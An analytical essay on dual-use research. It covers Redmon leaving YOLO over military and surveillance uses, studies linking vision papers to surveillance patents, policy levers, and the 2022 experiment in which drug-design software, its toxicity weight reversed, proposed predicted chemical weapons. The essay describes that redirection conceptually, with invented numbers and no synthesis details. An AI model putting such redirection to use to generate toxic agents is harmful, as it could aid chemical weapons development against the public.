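*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) is a technical report, full of jokes, on the third version. Its last section asks what people will do with these detectors. Many of the researchers worked at Google and Facebook, and the report sarcastically predicts that the companies will use the technology to harvest personal information. It also mentions the military, the other big funder, and its record of killing people with new technology. A footnote discloses that the Office of Naval Research and Google funded the author. Redmon hoped that most users were doing harmless things such as counting zebras in a national park, but he thought that researchers had a duty to consider possible harm and look for ways to reduce it. The report proposes no specific way to do this, and it links to the code, which anyone could download. *ImportAI 88* (Import AI, 2018), a newsletter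 issued that April, commented that a tool as broadly useful as YOLO would attract bad actors too.

In November 2019 Redmon appeared on Raw Data's podcast *Training Computers to See* (2019) to talk about uses of his work that he had never envisioned and that might kill people. A naval research office had supported the first version, which makes "never" a little surprising, but that office also funds a lot of basic science not aimed at building weapons, so he could have known who was paying without knowing what they would build.

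Redmon announced his decision in February 2020, during an argument on Twitter. NeurIPS had just asked authors to describe the broader impact of their work, and Roger Grosse, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that somebody should withhold because of its impact. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*, Redmon replied that he had stopped his research, although he enjoyed it, because the military applications and privacy concerns "became impossible to ignore". He also said he felt some humiliation at having once believed that science was apolitical and always good. By then he was in a programming-languages laboratory.

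Reports differ on how much of the field he condemned. An article from DeepLearning.AI, *Code No Evil*, applies his phrase "almost no upside and enormous downside risk" to computer vision as a whole. Synced reports that he made a similar judgement about face recognition. The narrower version seems more likely, since he wrote warmly in his thesis a year later about what computer vision can do for medicine and ecology.

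Grosse thought that specialists should predict the effects of research because predicting them is hard. Redmon called this a bad argument for not thinking about one's own work. Kevin Zakka, then a master's student at Stanford, suggested that Redmon could have used his standing to raise awareness instead of leaving. Others suggested that he work only on medical images. The Decoder reported that some critics thought the field needed people with his scruples to stay.

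### The versions that followed

Alexey Bochkovskiy, who had long maintained his own copy of Redmon's code, released YOLOv4 with Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao in April 2020, two months after the announcement. The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 later that year, and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, developed YOLOv6. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026) describes twelve numbered versions after Redmon's three. The latest are YOLO26, which no longer needs the step that removes duplicate boxes, and YOLO27. In preliminary results, the most accurate YOLO27 model scores 60.4 on COCO under a strict measure, compared with 33.0 for YOLOv3. It takes about 2 milliseconds per picture instead of 51, but on a much newer graphics card.

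It's debatable whether this is still one method. The two larger YOLO27 models use a transformer to produce a set of objects directly, so they share the 2015 network's name and purpose but little of its mechanism. Redmon wrote the software Darknet to run YOLO, and its current maintainers at Darknet/YOLO complain in the *Darknet FAQ* that companies have reused the YOLO name and raised the version number to look newer. Redmon's last version, YOLOv3, also stayed in use. One review, *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), called it still the most popular of the series but gave no figures.

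Civilian uses are easy to find. By the time of his thesis, Redmon could cite researchers using his software in medicine, underwater robotics, assistive technology and ecology. A second review with the same main title, *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), covers only farming. Sapkota and Karkee list surveillance alongside medical imaging and agriculture as an ordinary field of application.

Military use is also documented, at least in a student project. In the bachelor's thesis *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV* at Kyiv-Mohyla Academy, Solovei (2025) retrained a small YOLOv8 model to recognise military objects from drones. Mean average precision rose from 30.5% to 73.6%, and from 16.9% to 51.2% under a stricter rule for how well the boxes must fit. Part of that gain reflects the new list of objects, because the original model was trained on the COCO categories, which don't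 include tanks.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on existing open-source vision models, and that companies train small models on small datasets. People still decide whether to engage a target. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. The study shows that openly published vision research reaches weapons, but not that any particular drone runs YOLO. Many people would also count the defence of Ukraine as a good use, which complicates any attempt to steer a method away from "the military" in general.

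### Would it have happened without him?

According to the replaceability argument, a researcher whose work others would have done anyway prevents no harm by stopping. YOLO fits this argument unusually well. In his thesis, Redmon says that rivals developed two similar detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, at the same time as YOLO. The second versions of YOLO and SSD came out within a month of each other and chose the shapes of their boxes with the same technique. He calls this "convergent development". Inventors rarely have a motive to play down their own originality, so his account carries some weight. But SSD wasn't fully independent, since it appeared six months after YOLO and the SSD paper compares its results with YOLO's.

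Redmon's versions of YOLO came out in June 2015, December 2016 and April 2018, at intervals of 18 and 16 months. YOLOv4 followed 24 months later. If he had kept to his earlier pace, the next version would have come six to eight months sooner, which is a rough upper limit on the delay his exit caused. But users had alternatives in the meantime, such as a detector called RetinaNet. It already scored 40.8 on COCO in 2018, well above YOLOv3, although it was almost four times slower.

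Nobody has the figures needed to estimate how this delay affected people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 projects a month would have adopted the next version, five of them harmful. A seven-month delay would then postpone 700 projects, 35 of them harmful. If most of them used YOLOv3 or RetinaNet in the meantime, the delay changed almost nothing for anyone. If they waited, it held back 19 harmless or useful projects for every harmful one. The proportion of harmful projects is the same in either case, so the delay isn't steering. People who disagree about whether training on human feedback sped up commercial AI lack similar figures.

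When he left, he could not withdraw what he had already released. The code and the trained models were public, and his thesis describes, with some pride, a community whose members help one another install the software and train new models even when he is unavailable. He probably wrote that passage around 2018, since it refers to a 2017 talk as "last year". Because the community did not depend on his help, the project would continue despite his objections.

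The replaceability argument assumes that one person's refusal doesn't change what others do, but it may. Redmon seems to have had this in mind when he said that face recognition would not be developed if enough researchers thought about its risks. If one research group in a hundred stops, it makes no difference, but if ninety stop, that might end a line of research, and somebody has to go first. A scientist interviewed for Internet Health Report (2022) gives the example of Dragonfly, Google's project for a censored search engine in China. After one employee, Jack Poulson, resigned, others followed, and Google eventually gave up the project. In Mozilla's podcast *The Tech We Won’t Build* (2022), Yves Moreau adds that technology workers can afford to refuse because they can easily find another job.

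Dragonfly is only a partial parallel. Journalists and US politicians were attacking the project at the same time, so the resignations may not have been decisive. It also belonged to one company, whose managers could cancel it, whereas nobody can cancel a published method. There is little sign that Redmon's exit led to anything similar. NeurIPS had announced its new requirement before he spoke up, and work on detectors didn't visibly slow down. He may have influenced younger researchers' choice of subject, but nobody seems to have measured this. The argument doesn't count against someone who refuses because taking part would be wrong, whatever the consequences.

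### What a licence could have done

An inventor might try to set conditions on a method instead of leaving, but Redmon released YOLO as "free for any use". SourceForge's *Darknet YOLO* lists a later version of the code as public domain, meaning that nobody holds rights in it to enforce. Ultralytics does attach conditions to its versions, but they don't depend on what the detector looks for. Its open-source licence can require people who distribute products built on the software to publish their own code, and companies can pay for a different licence to avoid this.

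Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use and adapt a model but forbid a list of uses, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the list as well. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under such a licence in 2022. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, wrote a similar family of licences. One of them, the *ImpACT License Low Risk*, requires anyone who distributes a model or an adapted version to include the restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreements.

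Suppose a laboratory releases a model on these terms, a company adapts it, and a police force uses the result for a forbidden purpose. The laboratory can sue the company if the company didn't pass on the restrictions, and the company can sue the police if their contract includes them. Whether the laboratory can sue the police directly depends on the wording and on local law. The people being filmed usually can't sue under the licence, because they have neither a contract nor a copyright, though privacy law may help them. None of these lawsuits can begin until someone discovers what the police are running on their own computers. Governments are especially hard to stop. If the US government infringes a copyright, the owner can claim money but can't get a court to forbid the use, and a foreign army can usually ignore a legal demand.

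Copyright also protects code as written, not the idea behind it, and courts have not settled how far it protects a trained model's numbers. Several teams rewrote YOLO in another programming language, and a restriction on Redmon's code would not have bound a team that worked from his paper. The Ai2 licences cover data and models, while Ai2 releases its code separately under permissive terms. Restrictions of this kind therefore apply to the model rather than the code, and are strongest when retraining the model is too expensive. Redmon estimated that training a leading detector took days and thousands of dollars, which few armies or companies would find prohibitive.

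### Back to computer vision, with satellite images

On his website, Redmon now describes himself as a research scientist at Ai2 who works on machine learning for the environment. He is one of the main modelling authors on *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which presents a vision transformer trained on satellite images and maps of 285,288 places. Partner organisations use the model for mangrove conservation, ecosystem mapping and food security, and Ai2's *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026) adds deforestation and wildfire risk to the list of uses. Many environmental groups have no engineers, so Ai2 also provides tools for labelling data, fine-tuning the model and running it.

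Redmon has thus chosen an application, which he never did in his work on YOLO. Building these tools is a way to steer by helping one side, as with the labelled tumour scans in the earlier example. But the work isn't purely applied. Herzog and colleagues also introduce a new training procedure, and they published the code and trained models. The images have a resolution of 10 metres per pixel, so a car takes up less than one pixel and the tools can't follow individuals. This limit is a by-product of accuracy tests rather than a safeguard, since the team tried sharper images of 2.5 metres per pixel and found no significant improvement.

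This time Ai2 also sets conditions on use. It releases the model under its own licence and asks users to follow its guidelines for responsible use. Voxel51, a software company whose tools work with the model, says the licence bars military use and use by extractive industries such as mining. Ai2 would face the same difficulties as any other licensor in enforcing these restrictions.

In 2026 Redmon also spoke at a workshop on AI for peace at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. His talk drew on what he had thought and read since leaving the field, and it was similar to what Zakka had suggested six years earlier.

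## Computer vision papers and the surveillance patents that cite them

When Redmon left computer vision over its uses, he had little more than impressions of how common they were. A team from Stanford, the University of Washington, Trinity College Dublin and Ai2, where Redmon now works, later tried to measure how much of the field contributes to surveillance. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) traced the papers of one conference to the patents that cite them. *Nature* published a revised version in 2025 as "Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology".

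### How the study counted

The study uses papers from CVPR, the most influential computer vision conference, where Redmon and colleagues also presented YOLO. It links more than 19,000 of these papers, from 1990 to 2020, to more than 23,000 patents. Patents are a convenient record because they are public and applicants have to describe what their invention does.

The team closely read a random sample of 100 pairs, each made up of a paper from the 2010s and a patent citing it. Six people noted the most specific kind of data about humans that each document targeted.

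| Most specific target | Papers (of 100) | Patents (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, usually faces | 35 | 27 |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36 | 38 |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18 | 16 |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences or location | 1 | 5 |
| Unspecified, such as "objects" or "images" | 9 | 13 |
| Only non-human data | 1 | 1 |

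By this count, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involve extracting data about humans. The preprint sometimes gives 90% for the two together, but its numbers add up to 176 of 200, or 88%. The press release for the *Nature* version, reprinted in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, gives the two percentages separately. Since every paper in the sample is cited by a patent, the 90% may not hold for the rest of the field.

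Nobody could read 23,000 patents this closely, so the team searched them for 57 words and phrases, among them "surveillance", "prisoner" and "license plate". A single match made a document a "surveillance patent". Of the papers from the 1990s, 664 had at least one patent citing them, and for 50% of these at least one was a surveillance patent. In the 2010s the share was 79% of 2,327 papers. (Each "decade" covers eight years, because the conference skipped two years in the 1990s and the team left out 2018 and 2019, whose papers had not had time to attract patents.)

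These shares, which come from the preprint, work out to about 332 and 1,838 papers, a 5.5-fold increase in line with the fivefold rise in the *Nature* release. Most of the increase reflects a 3.5-fold rise in the number of papers cited by any patent. The number linked to surveillance patents would have risen by that much even if the share had stayed at 50%.

To see whether a few institutions were responsible, Kalluri and colleagues also looked at institutions with at least ten papers that patents cite. For 74% of these institutions, surveillance patents cited most of those papers. The same was true of 83% of countries and 69% of subfields. Trinity College Dublin names Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the three largest contributors. These are also among the largest producers of computer science research in general, so their rank is weak evidence of any special interest in surveillance.

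### From a keyword to a working camera

The study's definition of surveillance covers any gathering of data that somebody could connect to other people, so it includes a driverless car that detects pedestrians. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, defended this choice in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, saying that such cars film people without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. That is a fair point about the recordings, but the definition still puts a system that brakes for pedestrians in the same category as one that follows a dissident across a city.

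The keywords can also produce false matches. The list includes "hand", "man", "office" and "ad", so a patent for a fruit-sorting machine could match because it contains the phrase "on the other hand". To check for this, the team read ten random patents for each word and dropped the unreliable words, such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. But ten patents is a small sample, and a word that produces a false match in one patent out of ten has a 35% chance of showing no errors.

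The share could also have risen from 50% to 79% simply because each paper attracted more patents, even if the papers' subjects hadn't changed. More than 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, roughly half, contained a listed word. If each patent independently had a 50% chance of a match, a paper cited by one patent would have a 50% chance of counting, a paper cited by two would have a 75% chance, and a paper cited by three would have an 87.5% chance. Kalluri and colleagues don't adjust for this in the preprint, but they do have separate evidence that the subjects changed. Typical title words in the 1990s were "shape", "edge" and "surfaces", while in the 2010s they included "semantic", "action" and "person".

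Many patented inventions never reach a customer. *Win, lose or draw?* (Walsh, Lee and Jung, 2016) surveyed US inventors about triadic patents, which applicants file in the United States, Europe and Japan. Companies had commercialised 55% of them. Triadic patents are expensive to obtain, so the rate for ordinary patents may well be lower.

A citation also doesn't show that the inventor needed the paper. Patents cite papers mainly to mark out what is legally new, and a lawyer or patent examiner may add the reference. Arts and Melluso report in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* that, in earlier surveys, roughly 50–70% of the papers cited in patents were unimportant to the invention. The pilot survey in *Toward a better understanding of front-page and full-text patent references to science* asked the stricter question of whether the paper was crucial. Inventors said yes for 19% of the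 references on a patent's front page and 6% of those in its text, but only 122 inventors replied.

A rough calculation shows how much these doubts could matter. Suppose 1,000 patents match a keyword and 800 of them concern surveillance (an invented figure). If companies commercialise 55% of those, 440 remain, and if the cited paper mattered to 40% of the 440, 176 remain. This treats the three rates as independent and assumes that they hold for computer vision, which nobody has shown.

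Patent citations can also understate how much surveillance technology draws on research. Arts and Melluso report that 30–65% of patents whose inventors relied on research cite no papers. The database behind the Kalluri study finds only about 78% of the citations that do exist. An intelligence agency that builds its own system has little reason to patent it. The Kalluri study is good evidence that research on seeing people is common and that commercial inventors use it. It doesn't measure how many cameras are watching people as a result, and the headline on Scimex's page, that most computer-vision research "is for spying on people", goes well beyond the study's evidence.

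### A narrower count

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found a much lower figure. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) used a language model to identify the tasks that papers address, and counted six tasks as visual surveillance: recognising faces, recognising the same person across cameras (person re-identification), recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system. About 14,000 of roughly 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019 (5.5%) addressed at least one of these tasks. The share hardly changed over the five years.

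The CSET team deliberately excluded vehicle tracking and tasks with many other uses, such as removing noise from images, which helps wedding photographers as much as the police. They also left out vague terms like "video surveillance" and "public safety", but even with these terms the total would have been less than 7%.

The counts of 5.5% and 90% differ partly because they have different denominators. The first is a share of nearly the whole English-language literature, and the second is a share of patent-cited papers from one elite conference. They also used different criteria. Acharya and colleagues asked whether a paper's stated problem was one of six surveillance tasks, and Kalluri and colleagues asked whether its technique extracts any data about people or the places they live and work in. A paper on labelling the furniture in an office counts only in the second study.

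In the CSET brief, general-purpose tasks such as object detection appeared in roughly half of the 68,400 vision papers from 2019 in which the model found a task. That is about 34,000 papers, compared with some 3,700 on the surveillance tasks, and it may be the brief's most useful number for anyone who wants to steer the field. If every researcher had refused to work on the six surveillance tasks, most of the general work would have continued, and surveillance would have gone on benefiting from it. For example, the most cited paper on person re-identification in 2019 suggested that general tricks for training neural networks had contributed more to recent progress than methods designed for the task.

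### Neutral tools or stated uses

The argument that technology is neutral has a long history outside computing. In a 2014 essay whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", the philosopher Joseph Pitt argued that technologies have no values of their own. In computer vision, the argument is stronger than that slogan suggests, because a car that brakes for pedestrians has to detect them just as a street camera does. The people who put up the camera, keep the recordings and decide whom to arrest know what they are doing, and the law can hold them responsible. Blaming the inventor may make it easier for them to avoid that responsibility. Someone can accept all this and still think that the harms are large and that the inventor foresaw them.

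Kalluri and colleagues reply that the documents themselves state the uses. One paper lists "people monitoring in public areas" among its applications, and one patent mentions automated patrols of the US borders with Canada and Mexico. Another paper states that "objects" will include parts of the human body. A paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but tiny labels in its first figure include "person sitting". If a field routinely tests its methods on people, using them on people is their ordinary use, and "unforeseen dual use" describes it poorly. The team also looked for documents that guaranteed people control over the data about them, and found none among the 200.

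This is convincing for the 71 papers that target bodies or parts of bodies, and less so for the 18 about homes, offices and streets. Even for the 71, the preprint's claim that the authors "fully anticipated" surveillance is too strong. A researcher who writes about controlling a television with gestures expects the method to work on hands, but may never have considered that the police might use it. The table records which data a document targets, but papers state much less consistently how those data will be used.

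The two sides are also partly talking about different things, the method itself and the data and tasks that come with it. YOLO's arithmetic treats category 14 like any other category, as a defender of neutrality would expect. But somebody decided that "person" belonged on the list, and that researchers all over the world would compare their detectors on it. As a result, a downloaded detector finds people without retraining, whereas Solovei had to retrain one to find military equipment. So although the method is close to neutral, the choice of data and tasks makes some uses easier than others.

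Researchers can also foresee a use without intending it. *ReGraph* (2026) presents a model of how the brain might recognise what someone is doing regardless of the background. Its main purpose is neuroscience, but the researchers warn in its impact statement that others could repurpose the technique for mass surveillance or monitoring workers, harms that few papers discuss. They released only research code and models trained on 33 kinds of interaction between hands and objects. That narrow training makes the models less useful to police or employers, but anyone with other footage could still retrain the method.

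### Datasets, funders and buyers

If data and tasks influence a field's direction, it matters who chooses them, and that is often whoever pays for the first good dataset. From 1993, a counterdrug programme of the US Department of Defense funded FERET, a collection of more than 14,000 photographs of about 1,200 people, which became a standard test for face recognition. A public test like this gives hundreds of research groups a score to improve, and a better score is the easiest way to get a paper accepted.

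Market-1501, a dataset from six cameras at a supermarket, was such a test for person re-identification. According to Acharya and colleagues, the number of papers on the task rose from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, and accuracy on the dataset levelled off at about 95%. The dataset surely contributed to the rise in papers, but demand from Chinese buyers may have mattered as much, since 56% of the papers came from China.

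Withdrawing a dataset has much less effect than publishing it. Duke University filmed about 2,000 people on its campus for another re-identification dataset, and took it down in 2019 after public criticism. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found that researchers kept using copies and modified versions. Redmon had no way to recall his code either.

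The best evidence on buyers comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of local protests with government contracts for face recognition. After unrest, local authorities bought more of the technology, and later protests became less frequent. The companies that won the contracts then produced more new software, for commercial customers as well as for the government. So a buyer with a repressive purpose can speed up an industry's work in general, including its work on harmless products, which is an example of the complementarity that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

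Researchers have some influence too. Abeba Birhane, one of the leaders of the Kalluri study, suggests in the Trinity College Dublin release that they could use a right to conscientious objection, protest together against surveillance projects, or turn to studying the field's ethics. A collective refusal could do more than Redmon did by refusing alone, but it would mostly affect the small share of papers openly about surveillance.

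### Taxes, subsidies and public purchasing

Some economists want governments to change what is profitable to invent. Daron Acemoglu of MIT has argued for this in several works on the direction of technology. He reasons that companies invent what they can sell, which may differ from what is good for society. In *Harms of AI* (2021), he applies this to the monitoring of workers, where part of the employer's gain is simply the employees' loss.

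Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera system costs an employer 5 a year and brings in 10, of which 3 comes from extra output and 7 from wages the employer no longer has to pay to keep staff motivated. The employer gains 5 and the employees lose 7, so society is worse off by 2, before counting any loss of privacy. A tax of more than 5 would stop the purchase. If enough employers faced the tax, developers would also have less reason to improve such systems.

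Existing US taxes may encourage companies to automate. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, puts the effective US tax rate on labour above 25% and the rate on equipment and software at roughly 5–10% in the 2010s. A company that replaces a supervisor with cameras therefore saves tax as well as a salary. Acemoglu proposes narrowing this gap and spending public research money on technologies that make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

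In the working paper *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask when such steering is worth its cost. They object to the textbook advice, which is to let innovation go wherever it produces the most and then compensate the losers, because compensation is expensive in practice. In another example with made-up numbers, one invention raises owners' income by 15 and lowers workers' income by 5, for a total gain of 10. A second invention raises owners' income by 2 and workers' income by 4, for a total gain of 6.

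If the government can move money without loss, the first invention is better. The owners pass 9 to the workers and keep 6, and the workers end up with a gain of 4. But if taxes discourage work and investment, so that each unit that reaches the workers costs the owners 2, the same transfer costs 18 and leaves the owners 3 worse off than before the invention. The second invention is then better for the owners and just as good for the workers. The harder it is to redistribute income, the stronger the case for steering.

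Korinek and Stiglitz write about wages, so applying their argument to surveillance is a stretch, though a reasonable one. If money is a poor substitute for privacy, compensating people for lost privacy is harder than compensating them for lost wages, which strengthens the case for preventing the loss. Korinek and Stiglitz also expect redistribution to become a better policy than steering if machines eventually make most labour worth very little.

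There is good evidence from the car industry that prices can redirect invention. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied car makers' patents and found that companies facing higher fuel prices, including tax, invented more in electric and hybrid technology and less in combustion engines. But a fuel tax is easy to apply because petrol is easy to measure. A surveillance tax needs a legal definition of surveillance, and the two studies above show how much reasonable definitions can differ. A broad definition would also tax cars that detect pedestrians in order to brake, while a narrow one would encourage companies to avoid the tax by relabelling their products with general terms such as "object detection".

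A second objection is that, while petrol has millions of buyers, the main customers for surveillance include police forces, armies and border agencies, which would pay the tax out of public money. Rules on purchasing make more sense for them than taxes. In 2019 San Francisco banned its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. The ban did not apply to shops or landlords, and a national government that wants the technology is unlikely to copy the ban.

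If a subsidy for tumour detection pays for general improvements in computer vision, it also helps street surveillance. It favours medicine only where it buys things of little use elsewhere, such as labelled scans, clinical trials and software that fits into a radiologist's working day.

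## A drug-design model with its toxicity score reversed

Adapting a tumour detector for a street camera requires at least a new set of pictures. In 2021, however, a small drug company found that its medicine-design software could propose likely poisons instead after only a little extra programming.

The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals of Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. It had been asked to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery by the organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on how new science affects the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The company's scientists had used computers in medical research for decades, but they admit in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) that they had never thought about such misuse. Two of them,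 Fabio Urbina and the chief executive Sean Ekins, described their experiment in a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Their co-authors were two arms-control specialists, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute that helps to run the conference.

Software of this kind combines a generator that proposes molecules with predictors, trained on laboratory data, that estimate how each one would behave in the body. Normally a molecule gains points for a predicted medical effect and loses them for predicted toxicity, and the generator learns to propose more molecules like the high scorers. For the conference, the team awarded points for predicted toxicity as well. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program proposed about 40,000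 candidates in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and many apparently new molecules, some of which the software rated as more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had already used the program to look for medicines that act on the same protein as that nerve agent, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. The US National Institutes of Health helped pay for the company's software, but the software's medical purpose did little to limit what it could do.

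### What the minus sign does

The general point needs no chemistry. Suppose a program gives every candidate

score = benefit − w × predicted harm

where w is a weight that the company chooses. The table shows four unnamed candidates with invented values.

| Candidate | Benefit | Predicted harm | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = −1 | Score if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
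| B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 9 | −3 | 15 | 6 |

With w = 1, the order is A, B, C, D, and the company takes A forward. With w = −1, the formula adds the harm instead of subtracting it, and D moves from last place to first. The new order, D, B, A, C, isn't an exact reversal because benefit still counts. A generator makes the difference larger because it proposes new molecules that resemble the current highest-ranked ones, so w = 1 leads to more molecules like A and w = −1 to more like D.

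The model learned nothing new between the two settings. It had already scored D's harm at 9, because the company needed that estimate to reject D. Using a model to avoid a property requires that the model can detect it, and a better predictor of harm improves both settings. In the earlier example, the hospital and the street camera shared only their arithmetic. The two uses of the drug software also share their data and their trained predictors, including the harm predictor, which is a safety feature.

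A company could avoid having a sign to reverse by using a model that can't predict harm, which is the same as setting w to 0. But the candidates would then rank A, B, D, C, so a company that tests its top three in the laboratory would test D, the most harmful of the four, instead of C. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, likewise warn that accurate toxicity predictors are critical for preventing accidental harm. They also found that simply leaving out sensitive data doesn't stop a model from extrapolating to it.

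### Forty thousand predictions

The team didn't make or test any of the molecules. Ekins says in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a post on his website, that they also didn't look into whether the new ones could be made. The King's College London announcement nevertheless describes 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic", without the word "predicted".

The missing word matters because extreme properties are rare, and a search for something rare turns up many false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 candidates are extremely toxic, and that a predictor flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 + 999 = 1,089 candidates, of which only about one in twelve is extremely toxic. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for this experiment.

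The program proposed known weapons. Ekins regards this as validation, and it is some evidence that the predictions weren't nonsense. But the team had steered the search towards molecules similar to one of those weapons. Someone who wants a known weapon also wouldn't need the program to discover it. The evidence is weakest for the new molecules because, according to the team, they looked quite unlike the chemicals the toxicity predictor was trained on.

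The people who ran the experiment were also experts who build such models for a living, so it provides limited evidence about what amateurs could do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its scientific advisers use the experiment to illustrate that some models can reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous chemicals. They may be right, but an experiment run by experts doesn't show this.

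*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review of cancer drug design (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026), gives a narrower reading. It concludes that the team showed how easily someone can redirect a generator and how many candidates the search then produces, but not that any particular candidate is toxic. In their view the hazard lies in the redirection, so it would remain even if all 40,000 candidates were harmless. This reading fits the evidence better, but the size of the hazard then depends on what a person could do with such a list, which the experiment didn't address.

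### Was design the obstacle?

Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist and former head of the OPCW's laboratory, replied in the same journal with a letter, "No chemical killer AI (yet)". *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) cites him for the point that methods for making traditional chemical weapons are already known and partly published. Following a known method is easier than working out how to make a new compound, so someone planning an attack has little need for a model that generates new ones.

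Brackmann and colleagues add that a newly invented agent would still legally be a chemical weapon. The convention, which has 193 member states, covers any toxic chemical unless it is meant for a permitted purpose such as medicine or industry. Its lists of chemicals are used for inspections and don't limit the ban. This partly avoids Hähnel's objection that lists of dangerous goods are never complete, although inspectors still have to know what to look for. The paper comes from Spiez Laboratory and ETH Zurich, and Invernizzi co-wrote both it and the original commentary, so it is more an attempt to put the experiment in proportion than an attack on it.

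Campbell and colleagues give a historical example of an attack with a known weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. German chemists had discovered the agent in the 1930s, so the cult had to make it but needed no help designing it.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thought regulating the software could be premature unless somebody showed that it could readily help develop weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that a fast supply of candidates could still speed up the work.

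Experiments probably can't settle this disagreement. The most direct test of whether a generated design could become a weapon would be to make one, which would be dangerous and, outside a few permitted defensive purposes, illegal. Regulators will therefore probably have to decide on indirect evidence. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought the team was right to stop once it had shown a potential threat.

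*A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), published that July, answers Blum. In his post, Ekins replies to people who asked what the work was worth if nobody had made any of the molecules. He writes that drug companies are under pressure to make and test the molecules their software proposes, and that another company or individual might not have the same ethical checks. The data, the algorithms and sufficiently powerful computers are widely available. The journal and its reviewers had asked the team to remove many details, and when people emailed to ask for the molecules, the company refused.

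Blum and Ekins can both be right, because they mostly address different questions. Blum addresses how much the software would help an attacker now, while Ekins wanted a profession that had never considered the matter to start doing so. Brackmann and colleagues accept that the experiment was a wake-up call. They also recall that experts once feared 3D printing would let people make weapons equipment while avoiding export controls, and that by 2022 this had not happened in the way they had feared.

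### Who holds the weight, and who makes the molecule

Anyone who runs the program can change the sign of w, and no published form of the scoring formula can prevent that. A developer who wants to prevent it has to keep the program private. The company was already doing so. According to Ekins, it had not licensed the software to anyone and used it only on clients' projects under its own control.

Urbina and colleagues suggested that other developers screen their users and offer models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a program on the developer's computers. Only the developer can then change w. But a customer who receives the harm estimates along with the candidates can still sort the list from most to least harmful, so the API would also have to withhold the most harmful candidates or their scores. Ekins told Scientific American that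 an API could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity and limit how many each user generates.

The OPCW's advisers list similar measures for companies that sell software for planning how to make molecules. These companies could check who their users are and what they want, block attempts to design banned chemicals, and test new models for dangerous abilities before release. The advisers also want the OPCW to keep a list of these companies, with special attention to those that give the public access without checks.

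Campbell and colleagues point out that safeguards around a model don't restrict the use of open-source copies, and that determined groups can often get past them anyway. The company's generator resembled existing open-source programs, so keeping it private may have changed little. Stańczak and Niazi conclude that safeguards can't rely only on the skills, software and data being scarce, because all three are spreading.

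Controls can also come after the design stage. Campbell and colleagues describe the path to an attack as a chain of barriers, from intention through design, manufacture and testing to use. Each barrier demands skill or resources, so each is a chance to stop an attacker. Another calculation with invented numbers shows why the later barriers matter. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of finding a suitable design, a 2% chance of making it and a 20% chance of using it as planned. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Perfect design software would double this to 0.4%, and a control that halved the chance of manufacture would bring it back to 0.2%. If the group is satisfied with a known agent, its chance of finding a design is already close to 100%, so the software adds almost nothing.

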